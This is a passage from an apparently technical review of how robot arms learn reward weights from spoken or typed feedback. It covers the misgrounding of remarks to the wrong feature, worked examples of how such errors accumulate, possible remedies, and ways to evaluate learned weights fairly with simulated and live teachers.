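Under the same assumption, FLEX doesn't use the direction of a request either. "Go near the bowl" and "keep away from the bowl" both call for a feature about the bowl, and FLEX has to learn from a demonstration whether its weight is positive or negative. Demonstrations may be ambiguous even when the features are right. For example, a demonstration of the detour could also mean that the owner likes slow motion, and her sentence about the laptop would have resolved the ambiguity.

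It would be better to use the sentence both to add the feature and to set its initial weight. After adding the distance to the laptop, the software could give it a modest positive weight with a large uncertainty, and "even further" could raise that weight. Demonstrations and later corrections would then determine how large the weight should be. The FLEX paper suggests dropping its assumption in future work, but nobody has yet shown that the combination works better than FLEX alone.

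### When common sense misjudges the owner

A language model widens "laptop" to "electronics" because most people who protect a laptop from coffee would protect a phone too. But the owner of a robot arm that carries coffee may have an old phone that she doesn't care about. Or she may want the arm kept away from the laptop because the arm blocks her view of the screen, in which case the right category is whatever she is looking at.

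The earlier numbers give an idea of the stakes. Suppose she has the protective user's weights for the laptop, and the arm has to decide whether to take the detour around a phone. If she cares about the phone just as much, the direct path costs her 0.4 in reward. If she doesn't care about it at all, the detour costs her 0.8, because she values speed. With p as the probability that she cares, widening is better on average when

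0.4p > 0.8(1 − p)

or when p is above two thirds. A language model might well be right about most people and still be wrong about her.

This mistake would also be hard to undo in FLEX. The electronics feature replaces the laptop feature, so no choice of weight would protect the laptop without also protecting the phone. FLEX has no edit that narrows a feature, so it would have to add the laptop again and mask the electronics. A safer design would keep separate features for the laptop and other electronics. It could start with a smaller weight on the other electronics and raise it if she protects a second device. In the five-stage example, the feature widens only after the user has mentioned both the laptop and the phone, but in FLEX's introductory example it widens after one remark about the laptop.

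Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE works only when the language model's expectations agree with the behaviour the person wants. The FLEX paper says its method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, and Amin and colleagues warn that language models can amplify biases from their training data. However, the FLEX study used only preferences that almost anyone would guess, such as keeping a candle away from paper towels, so its good results don't show how often common sense would fail.

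Masked IRL is less exposed to this risk. Some of its simulated users wanted the coffee *close* to the laptop. GPT-4o only had to identify the laptop as relevant, and the demonstrations and the instruction conveyed the unusual direction of the preference.

Another safeguard is to ask the owner. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) had a language model question the person when it was uncertain about its estimate of what mattered to her. But a model may be confident that someone who protects her laptop also cares about her phone, and so not ask. The arm could instead ask "Should I keep away from your phone as well?" the first time a widened feature would change its path.

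## When feedback is attached to the wrong feature

Asking about the phone helps only if the owner's original remark was about the laptop. If she was complaining about the arm's speed, both the question and the stored weight concern the wrong feature. *Misgrounding* means tying an utterance to a feature the speaker did not mean. One mistake may do little harm, but a repeated one can give an irrelevant feature almost as much weight as the one she cares about.

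### Six causes

The table gives one remark to the coffee arm for each cause.

| Cause | Remark | What she meant | What the software changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous reference | "Not so close to that" | The laptop | Distance from the fork |
| Correlated features | "Much better", after a wider and slower run | The extra distance | Distance and speed |
| Wrong type of utterance | "Going round the back would have been better" | A path the arm didn't take | Features of the path it took |
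| Lost negation | "The phone, not the laptop" | The phone | Distance from the laptop |
| Missing feature | "You're dripping on the rug" | The rug, which isn't on the feature list | Speed |
| Too many features marked | "Careful with my laptop" | Distance from the laptop | Distance, speed and height |

A learner that mistakes the type of an utterance can treat a complaint as praise. In the chat game by Sumers and colleagues, "Top left would have been better" was an instruction with a positive sentiment score. If the classifier labels it an evaluation, that score raises the weights on whatever the learner just collected, which is what the teacher was criticising.

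The designer's prompt can lose a negation too. In QuickLAP, Abi Nader and colleagues ask a language model for a change in each weight "with direction", but they also tell it to pick a number between 0 and 6, so it can't lower a weight. Their features run from bad to good, so raising a weight is usually correct, but a driver who says "don't bother about the puddle" needs a weight lowered. In their prompt for the relevance mask, they do guard against correlated features by warning the model that a feature may be irrelevant even if the driver's push changed it a lot.

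FLEX, which edits a feature list after a typed correction, has a different weakness. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, FLEX prompts the language model to choose only the most likely object when several could explain a correction. The feature list keeps no record of the other candidates to fall back on if that guess is wrong.

When feedback is ambiguous, the errors could fall on several features. "Not so close to that", for example, might refer to the fork one day and a bowl the next. A missing feature or a pair of correlated features is likely to produce the same error every time, which is worse for learning.

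### What researchers have measured

Several tests measured a step in grounding, but each scored something different.

| Test | What had to be correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues, classifier | The type of utterance | F1 of 0.86 |
| Yang and colleagues, cube task | Whether a sentence matched the change between two trajectories | 84.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, button task | The same | 82.9% |
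| Hwang and colleagues, rewriting | Whether the intended meaning was among the rewritten instructions | 76.4% |
| Hwang and colleagues, masks | Which of 19 numbers describing the scene matter | F1 of 0.882 for clear instructions, 0.670 for vague ones |
| The FLEX paper | Whether an edit to the feature list was the expected one | 91.4% for adding, 94.3% for widening, 96.2% for masking |

The classifier's score measures how well the program chose where to look for the features. A message with the right label can still be attached to the wrong feature, for instance if the word list lacks the teacher's name for a colour. Sumers and colleagues give an example of their neural network failing on descriptions with negative sentiment, but they don't report how often it failed. They suggest that more data would help because such descriptions were rare.

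Yang and colleagues counted a test example as correct when the sentence's vector pointed in broadly the same direction as the change from one trajectory to the other. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The test didn't require the software to choose between features. If one trajectory is both faster and higher than another, the example counts as correct even when the vector for "move faster" really points towards height.

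Masked IRL provides the most direct evidence, because Hwang and colleagues also report the precision and recall of its masks. *Precision* is the share of numbers marked by GPT-4o that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of relevant numbers that it marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Vague, then rewritten | 0.705 | 0.882 |

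For "stay away from the laptop", six of the 19 numbers matter: three coordinates for the robot's hand and three for the laptop. If GPT-4o also marks the person's three coordinates, precision is 0.67 and recall is 1. If it marks the person instead of the laptop, both are 0.5. The high recall in the table therefore suggests that GPT-4o usually included the right object but often added others. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. Rewriting the vague instructions removed many of the extra marks but slightly lowered recall, probably because some rewrites named the wrong object and left out the right one.

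For FLEX, the researchers tested each of the three edits separately on 105 trials. They counted an edit as wrong if the language model changed something unnecessarily, missed a necessary change or chose the wrong feature. The three edits were correct in 91.4, 94.3 and 96.2 per cent of trials, so if their errors were independent, about 17 per cent of corrections would involve at least one wrong edit. Yet the full method earned almost the maximum reward in most of the same scenarios. Some wrong edits may have had little effect on the robot's path, or the five layouts in that test may have avoided them by chance. The researchers also wrote the corrections themselves, and the trials varied the layout much more than the wording.

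QuickLAP's results offer only indirect evidence about its masks. When the driving simulation used the mask without the language model's proposed shifts, the average weight error was 0.3687 for five of the six phrasings, from "Watch out for that thing" to "Steer clear of the cone", and 0.3870 for "Be careful". The five errors match to four decimal places, which suggests that GPT-4o marked the same features for all five phrasings. This consistency doesn't show that the masks were accurate, and the prompt had also told GPT-4o how the push changed each feature.

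None of these tests measures how often software ties ordinary remarks to the wrong reward feature. Averaging or ranking the figures would be a mistake because they count different things, a guess would score differently on each, and an F1 score is not a percentage of correct answers. Of the scores in the table, only the classifier's comes from people's own words, and it doesn't cover the choice of feature. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced the masks and edits, so newer models may do better.

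*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from language, describes connecting words to the parts of a task as a common bottleneck. According to the survey, the software has to map the words precisely enough to act on them, and more detailed wording doesn't necessarily make that possible.

### How a small error rate becomes a large weight

Suppose the owner cares about feature A (true weight 1) and not about feature B (true weight 0). All her remarks favour A, but the software attributes 15 per cent of them to B. That rate is similar to some of the error rates above, although none of those tests measured this kind of mistake.

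Each weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each remark counts as an observation that the chosen feature has a weight of +1, with a noise variance of 1. After k such observations, Bayes' rule gives

estimated weight = k / (k + 1)

because the observations add up to k and the prior counts as one more observation, of zero. The table uses the expected number of remarks for each feature.

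| Remarks so far | Tied to B | Weight on A | Weight on B | Standard deviation for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 15 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

The weight on B keeps growing because no feedback pushes it back toward 0, and the 85 remarks that the software correctly ties to A don't change it. The software's uncertainty about this weight also shrinks around the wrong value. The true value of 0 is about one standard deviation from the estimate after ten remarks and almost four after 100.

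A better parser only delays the problem. With an error rate of 1.5 per cent, B reaches 0.94 after 1,000 remarks.

The error can also change what the arm does. Suppose one path scores 0.3 higher on A and 0.4 lower on B than a second path, and the owner would prefer the first. After ten remarks, the arm still takes the first path, because the gain in A is worth 0.27 and the loss in B only 0.24. From the sixteenth remark on, it takes the second, so more teaching has made its behaviour worse.

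Individual learners would vary at first. After ten remarks, about one in five would have made no mistakes and would still give B a weight of 0. The average weight on B across learners would be 0.50, a little below the 0.60 in the table. After 100 remarks the average would be 0.93, and chance would make little difference by then.

The example assumes that the mistakes are independent, that they all go to the same feature with the same sign, and that a misplaced remark counts as much as a correct one. If the software spread its mistakes evenly over ten irrelevant features, each would have a weight of only 0.13 after ten remarks, but 0.60 after 100. If half the mistakes had the opposite sign, they would tend to cancel out. The least realistic assumption is that the owner never mentions B and keeps praising A however the arm behaves.

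### Trying remedies on the example

The next table applies some simple remedies to the same stream of remarks.

| Remedy | B after 10 remarks | B after 100 | A after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Silence about a feature counts as an observation of 0 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Silence about a feature counts as an observation of −1 | −0.64 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Split every remark, 85% to A and 15% to B | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
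| The owner rejects four out of five wrong changes | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

#### Counting silence as evidence

If the software treats every remark about A as weak evidence that B is worthless, the correct remarks partly offset the wrong ones. The weight on B then settles near 0.15 instead of continuing to grow with more teaching.

The strength of this evidence matters because treating silence as dislike turns the owner's indifference to B into a strong wish to avoid it. The same rule lowers the weight on any feature that she values but never mentions because the arm already handles it well. If she cares about keeping the mug upright and the arm has never tilted it, ten remarks about other things would lower that feature's weight from 0 to −0.91.

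The pragmatic learner in the chat game used a strong version of this rule and beat the literal learner, but it also treated neutral remarks as positive, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from interpreting silence. The rule was also fairly safe in that game because a learner could do well by finding the best objects and ignoring the rest, whereas a household robot also has to get the less important features right.

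#### Keeping the grounding uncertain

Splitting the credit for each remark in proportion to the parser's confidence has no effect in this example, although it seems cautious. If the parser is 85 per cent sure that each remark concerns A, B still receives 15 remarks' worth of evidence after 100 remarks.

Uncertainty is useful only if the software can later resolve it. Suppose the software has tied 17 of 20 remarks to A and three to B, and knows that its parser is wrong 15 per cent of the time. It compares the explanation that the owner talks only about A with the explanation that she talks about A and B equally often. The observed labels are over 200 times as probable under the first explanation (0.85¹⁷ × 0.15³, compared with 0.5²⁰), so the software can treat the three exceptions as probable mistakes. This comparison requires a good estimate of the parser's error rate for this person and this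 feature list. It could also lead the software to dismiss a real but minor preference that she seldom mentions.

The other way to settle it is to use a different kind of evidence, such as a push that accompanies the words, as in joint inference. Masked IRL succeeds with a penalty that demonstrations can override, which gives some support for keeping interpretations open to change. Hwang and colleagues also suggest adding an explicit measure of uncertainty to the masks.

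The agent in *Knowing When to Yield* treats corrections as hypotheses and can check claims about facts or procedures itself. The natural way to check a claim about a preference is to ask the person.

#### Showing the person what changed

After a remark, the arm could announce "I'll move more slowly from now on" and give its owner a chance to object. If she catches four out of five wrong changes, the effective error rate falls from 15 to 3 per cent. The weight on B still reaches 0.75 after 100 remarks, because the mistakes she misses add up. Showing her all the current weights from time to time could work better, since she would notice a large weight on B even if she had missed the mistakes that produced it.

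When she does object, the software should remove the mistaken observations. After 100 remarks, adding her objection as one more observation of zero would lower B only from 0.94 to 0.88. Deleting the 15 misplaced remarks would return B to 0, and moving them to A would also count them toward the correct feature.

Two earlier results offer limited support for this remedy. People found Sethuraman and colleagues' written rules easy to interpret, and Yow and colleagues could find and fix their program's wrong matches, though they had designed the program themselves. These results suggest that a readable record is useful, but they don't suggest that an ordinary owner would notice one wrong entry in it.

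#### Letting behaviour expose the mistake

Mistakes take fewer objections to correct early on. Once the arm starts taking the wrong path, the owner may say that she doesn't need so much of B. Suppose the software correctly counts each such objection as an observation of −1. After 20 remarks, one objection lowers B's weight from 0.75 to 0.40, which restores the right path, and three objections bring it to 0. After 100 remarks, two objections restore the path, but bringing the weight to 0 takes 15.

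This works only if A and B sometimes require different behaviour. In FLEX's coffee task, the missing feature for the phone went unnoticed until the researchers took the laptop away.

### Signs of misgrounding in use

In ordinary use, nobody knows the true weights, so the software has to look for symptoms.

A **repeated correction** is the easiest one to record. If the owner says "farther from the laptop" on Monday and again on Tuesday, the software should check what it changed on Monday before it makes another update. If it raised the weight on another feature, it probably misinterpreted the correction. If it raised the weight on distance but the arm stayed no farther from the laptop, the update may have been too small, or the planner may have had no better path.

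If the parser made random errors 15 per cent of the time, it would misread both remarks only about 2 per cent of the time. But it will probably misread a phrase it has misread before, so the software should try a different interpretation rather than run the same parser twice. If people don't repeat themselves, that is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since participants in the laundry study reacted less as the mistakes continued.

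The QuickLAP and FLEX questionnaires both asked people whether they had to keep correcting the robot. The answers were part of an ease-of-use score, which did not differ significantly between methods in either study. The studies had only 15 and 12 participants, so counting repeated requests might have revealed more than these ratings.

Unrequested changes in behaviour are hard to interpret because a good correction can have side effects. For example, an arm that keeps farther from the laptop may take longer because its route is longer. The software can check this by planning the next run twice, once with all the new weights and once with only the distance weight changed. If the arm slows down in both plans, the longer route explains it. If it slows down only with all the new weights, another changed weight is contributing to the slowdown.

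The FLEX questionnaire included a question on whether the robot had "wrongly updated its understanding" of things the participant didn't want to change. The answers are close to user reports of misgrounding, but participants could report only mistakes that affected the motion they watched.

When no weights explain an utterance, the feature list or the interpretation may be wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* uses the term *situational confidence* for an estimate of how well a robot can explain a person's input. A low estimate could serve as a warning. To apply it to speech, the robot would check whether even the best available weights make a remark plausible.

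In the example with A and B, this check would miss the mistake for a long time, because every observation is +1 and weights close to 1 on both features fit them all. The conflict appears only when the owner starts to object. After 100 remarks, the predicted score for a remark about B is 0.94. One objection of −1 is 1.9 standard deviations below that, which could easily be noise. The average of three objections is 3.1 standard deviations below, which would happen by chance only about once in 500 cases.

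Even then, a poor fit doesn't identify the cause. The owner may have changed her mind, the list may lack the feature she means, or the parser may have misread her remarks. The software should pause changes to B, reread the remarks behind the weight in light of her objections and, if the cause is still unclear, ask her. To do this, it must store her original words with the feature it chose for each remark, because the figure of 0.94 alone can't show that 15 remarks about something else produced it.

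## Testing whether the right weights were learned

In ordinary use, the coffee arm's software can only look for signs that a weight is wrong. Researchers can test the weights directly in an experiment by assigning someone a set of weights, or programming a simulated person with them, and comparing these with what the software learned. There are several ways to make this comparison, and the choice can change which learning method appears best.

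### Measures that disagree

The simplest measure is the *mean squared error* of the weights, the average squared difference between the learned and true values. Suppose the owner's true weights are 2 for distance and 1 for speed, or (2, 1). If the software learns (4, 2), the error is (2² + 1²)/2 = 2.5. If it learns (1, 2), the error is 1. Yet software with the weights (4, 2) ranks every pair of trajectories correctly, because doubling every weight doesn't change which trajectory scores higher. Given two trajectories with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the owner prefers the first, but software with the weights (1, 2) picks the second.

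Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, use a measure that ignores the overall size of the weights:

alignment = ŵ · w\* / (|ŵ| |w\*|)

Here ŵ is the learned list, w\* is the true one, and the bars stand for length. Alignment is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The error that Abi Nader and colleagues report for QuickLAP is closely related to alignment. If their rescaling gives each list a length of 1, the error equals 2(1 − alignment)/d, where d is the number of features. The same misalignment therefore produces a lower error when there are more features. Their simplest road has four weighted features and their largest has six, so the error would be a third lower on the largest.

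Another test is how often the software agrees with the person about which of two trajectories is better. Yang and colleagues used a stricter measure, *cross-entropy*, which also depends on how strongly the software expects her to prefer one trajectory, with lower values being better. The table compares four estimates of the weights (2, 1), and its last two columns use the two paths above.

| Learned weights | Mean squared error | Alignment | Cross-entropy | Picks the better path |
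|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.66 | Yes |
| (8, 4) | 22.5 | 1.00 | 1.09 | Yes |
| (1, 2) | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.04 | No |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.66 | Yes |

The estimate (2, 0) has the smallest squared error, although the software has learned nothing about speed. It would choose a path with features (0.5, 0) over one with (0.4, 0.9), even though the owner would much prefer the second. A test whose pairs differ mainly in distance would miss this mistake. The estimate (8, 4) does worse than (1, 2) on cross-entropy because it greatly overstates how consistently the owner would choose the better path.

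Researchers can also plan a trajectory with the learned weights and score it with the true ones. Wilde and colleagues divide its reward by that of the best trajectory, but this ratio fails when rewards are negative. For the user who dislikes fast motion, the direct path is worth −1.2 and the detour −0.8, so the worse path gets a ratio of 1.5. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the FLEX paper, avoids this by using normalized reward:

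normalized reward = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

This score depends on how bad the worst trajectory is. For the protective user, the direct path is worth 1.9 and the detour 2.3. If these are the only options, an arm that takes the direct path scores 0. If the researchers add a slow, high sweep straight over the laptop, worth −1, the same arm scores 0.88. Its regret is 0.4 in both cases. A normalized reward is therefore hard to interpret without a reference point, such as the 0.46 that a random trajectory earned in the ALGAE tests.

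A low reward may also result from planning errors. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that judging a reward function by the resulting behaviour confuses errors in the reward with errors in planning. The EPIC distance, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), compares two reward functions directly, and a small distance from the true reward predicts low regret. However, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) notes that EPIC gives little insight in real applications, where nobody can write down the true reward.

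A policy can also behave well even though its learned reward is bad. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied learned rewards that seem to work for the policy trained alongside them but can't be used to train a new policy from scratch. They call for more tests that retrain a policy this way.

People can rate behavior without a known reward, but their ratings cover only what they have seen. An owner could reasonably give top marks to the FLEX arm that avoided her phone only because the phone overlapped the laptop. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises the related problem that human approval often serves as both the training signal and the test. If the owner doesn't notice that the arm has slowed down, she won't correct it or lower her rating.

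*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews the measures used to evaluate robots that learn from people. It sorts most of them into two classes and shows that both can fail to indicate how good the learned behaviour is. A study should therefore report both the direction of the weights and the reward in new situations.

### What simulated speakers make easy

Simulated speakers are popular because researchers know the speakers' true weights and can run hundreds of simulations. But whoever programs a speaker decides what it mentions, how and when, and each decision can make the weights easier to learn.

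In the simulations by Yang and colleagues, the speaker tends to mention the improvement worth most to her, as the learner assumes people do. If the arm could gain 0.3 in distance and 0.1 in speed, the protective user would mention distance about 60 per cent of the time. Because the speaker roughly fits this assumption, the simulations can't show what happens when someone comments on whatever she saw last or complains about speed out of habit.

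Language's lead over choices in simulation also depends partly on how the researchers set the noise for each. The simulated user who made the choices follows the Boltzmann model and picks the worse trajectory 27 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 1. A wrong choice points the learner in the wrong direction, whereas a speaker who names her second most important feature usually still asks for a real improvement.

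The wording also made the test easier. After selecting a feature, the program picked a random sentence from all the paraphrases that GPT-3.5 had helped write for that feature. Yang and colleagues had set some sentences aside to test the language encoder, but they don't mention restricting the program to those, so it may have used sentences from the training data. Each sentence was also about a single feature, with no praise, hints or changes of subject.

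QuickLAP's simulated driver used six phrases, all meant to keep the car away from cones. A program that ignored the phrases and always raised the weight on cones would have appeared to understand them. On the two roads with other cars, the driver's true weight was 50 for distance from cars and 40 for distance from cones, yet none of the phrases was meant to be about cars. The software had to learn the driver's strongest preference from the steering or from the language model's guesses.

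Her four interventions also came at fixed times in each 220-timestep run, in windows such as timesteps 45 to 55 and 85 to 95. At the simulator's 30 steps per second, a run takes about seven seconds, with roughly one second between windows. With real speech, the same system needed several seconds per remark, so a live driver might have spoken again before the first update arrived. Every remark also came with a push, so the software did not have to infer which moment she meant.

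Using the same language model as both speaker and parser creates another problem. If the model writes "be careful" to mean the cone and reads it the same way, the test measures the model's agreement with itself. Ma and colleagues used language models to simulate users in their full tests of goal inference. The game-playing program by Colas and colleagues learned better from a language model's advice than from people's, so success with an artificial speaker may not carry over to people. Using a different model as the speaker would help, but using recorded remarks from people would be better.

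### What the people in the studies were doing

| Study | People | Preference they taught | What they watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues, live game | 148 | Assigned point values | The game |
| Abi Nader and colleagues, arm | 12 experts | Assigned, after they saw the target motion | A simulated arm |
| Abi Nader and colleagues, car | 15 | Assigned, after they saw the target driving | A simulated car |
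| The FLEX paper | 12 | Assigned, with the target motion on screen | A simulated arm |
| Yang and colleagues, reward learning | 10 | Assigned goals, but their own choice of speed | A real arm |

Most of these studies are too small to detect modest differences. Suppose three quarters of users would prefer a new method to an old one. If 12 people each name a favourite, a standard sign test would detect this preference only if at least ten chose the new method, which would happen just 39 per cent of the time. With 30 people, the chance of detecting the preference rises to about 80 per cent. Rating scales carry more information than a single vote, but finding no significant difference among 12 people is still weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

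The FLEX study and QuickLAP's car study also spread their participants over three methods and three tasks or road settings. If the researchers balanced the combinations, only about four people tried each method on each FLEX task, and about five tried each method on each QuickLAP road. This is enough to compare the methods overall but not to identify the tasks or roads where one of them fails.

When researchers assign participants a preference to teach, they can compare the learned weights with a correct answer, provided the participants understood the preference. The FLEX questionnaire checked this by asking participants what preferences they had been trying to teach. But when the target motion is on the screen, participants are partly spotting the difference between two animations. Someone who owns a real robot arm that serves coffee has no target motion to look at, and may not know how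 much delay she would accept until she has waited for her coffee.

To test whether the learned weights match people's own preferences, researchers can ask people to choose between pairs of trajectories that weren't used for teaching, then count how many of those choices the weights predict. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a similar measure, which compares a person's preferences over distributions of trajectories with those a reward function implies.

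People are inconsistent, so some pairs should appear twice to measure how often their answers change. If someone gives the same answer to 82 per cent of the repeated pairs, and her mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, her choices match her real preference 90 per cent of the time. Even perfect weights would then predict only 90 per cent of her choices.

A simulation also leaves out some of what people might react to. Someone could object sooner and more sharply to a real arm carrying a full mug over their own laptop than to an animation of it. The FLEX test with a physical arm reused corrections that participants had typed while watching the simulation, so nobody corrected the real arm as it learned.

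### Recorded and live teachers

Reusing old remarks in this way takes little effort and gives every method exactly the same input, but the remarks respond to a different learner's mistakes. Suppose someone says "farther" to an arm that passes the laptop at a distance of 0.2. If researchers later replay the remark to an arm that already keeps a distance of 0.8, that arm may move even farther away, and the speaker can't correct it because the remark was recorded earlier.

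Replay can also hide a method's worst faults, because recorded teachers can't react to the learner. A live teacher who sees that the learner has misunderstood rephrases her request and may eventually give up. In the chat game, the learners ranked differently with live teachers than with recorded ones. Replay is useful for finding faults during development, but researchers should use live teachers to compare the finished methods.

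In live tests, a method that learns quickly will receive more praise and fewer descriptions, so two methods don't get the same evidence. Researchers should therefore report how many remarks of each kind a method needed, alongside its final reward.

### A protocol for the coffee arm

A fair test could recruit people who contributed nothing to the training data or the prompts. This would hold out whole teachers, as the chat game did. Holding out only a few sentences isn't enough if the same person or language model wrote the rest. Half of the participants could teach assigned weights, so that the researchers could compare them exactly with the learned weights. The other half could teach their own preferences, which the researchers would check with new pairs of trajectories.

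During teaching, distance and speed should sometimes change together, as they do when the arm takes the detour. The test should then separate them, for example by taking the laptop away and offering a fast path and a slow one that are otherwise the same. If only one test layout in ten separates the features, an arm that had wrongly learned to prefer slow motion could still match the protective user's choices 90 per cent of the time, so the researchers should report the results for those layouts separately.

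Tests of the learned weights should also include earlier layouts. The FLEX test scored the learned features on all five of its stages after each stage, so it could detect both forgetting and a failure to generalize. Giving the learned weights to a second planner would show whether they work only with the planner used in teaching. Running each planner with the true weights would show how much reward it loses through its own errors.

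The test should include remarks designed to be difficult as well as remarks people make in their own words. "The phone, not the laptop" and "the laptop, not the phone" contain the same words but should change different weights. A learner that ignores word order, like the chat game's neural network, can't tell them apart. A vague remark such as "careful" may have no single correct feature. The software should then make a small change to the weights or ask a question, and the researchers can check whether it learns the right weights once the speaker explains.

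Each method needs a behaviour-only baseline, which learns only from pushes or choices, and a language-only baseline, which receives no information about the pushes or choices. QuickLAP's language-only variant doesn't qualify, because its prompts described the push. Pairing each push with a remark from a different trial is another useful check. If performance barely drops, the method is hardly using the words. This check would reveal little in QuickLAP's simulations, because all six phrases had the same purpose.

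Finally, the researchers should report misgrounding next to reward. They could play back the recording after each run and ask the speaker which feature she meant by each remark, with "something else" as an option. Waiting until the run is over matters because asking during it might teach her to use the software's vocabulary. They could then count how often the software changed the wrong feature's weight, and what share of the total weight change went to features she didn't mean. If she pushes the arm onto the detour because of the laptop, and the update adds 0.6 to the distance weight and takes 0.4 from the speed weight, 40 per cent of the change is misplaced. Two methods could both earn a normalized reward of 0.95 in the kitchen where they learned, but if one misplaced 5 per cent of the change and the other 40 per cent, the second is more likely to fail when someone moves the laptop.
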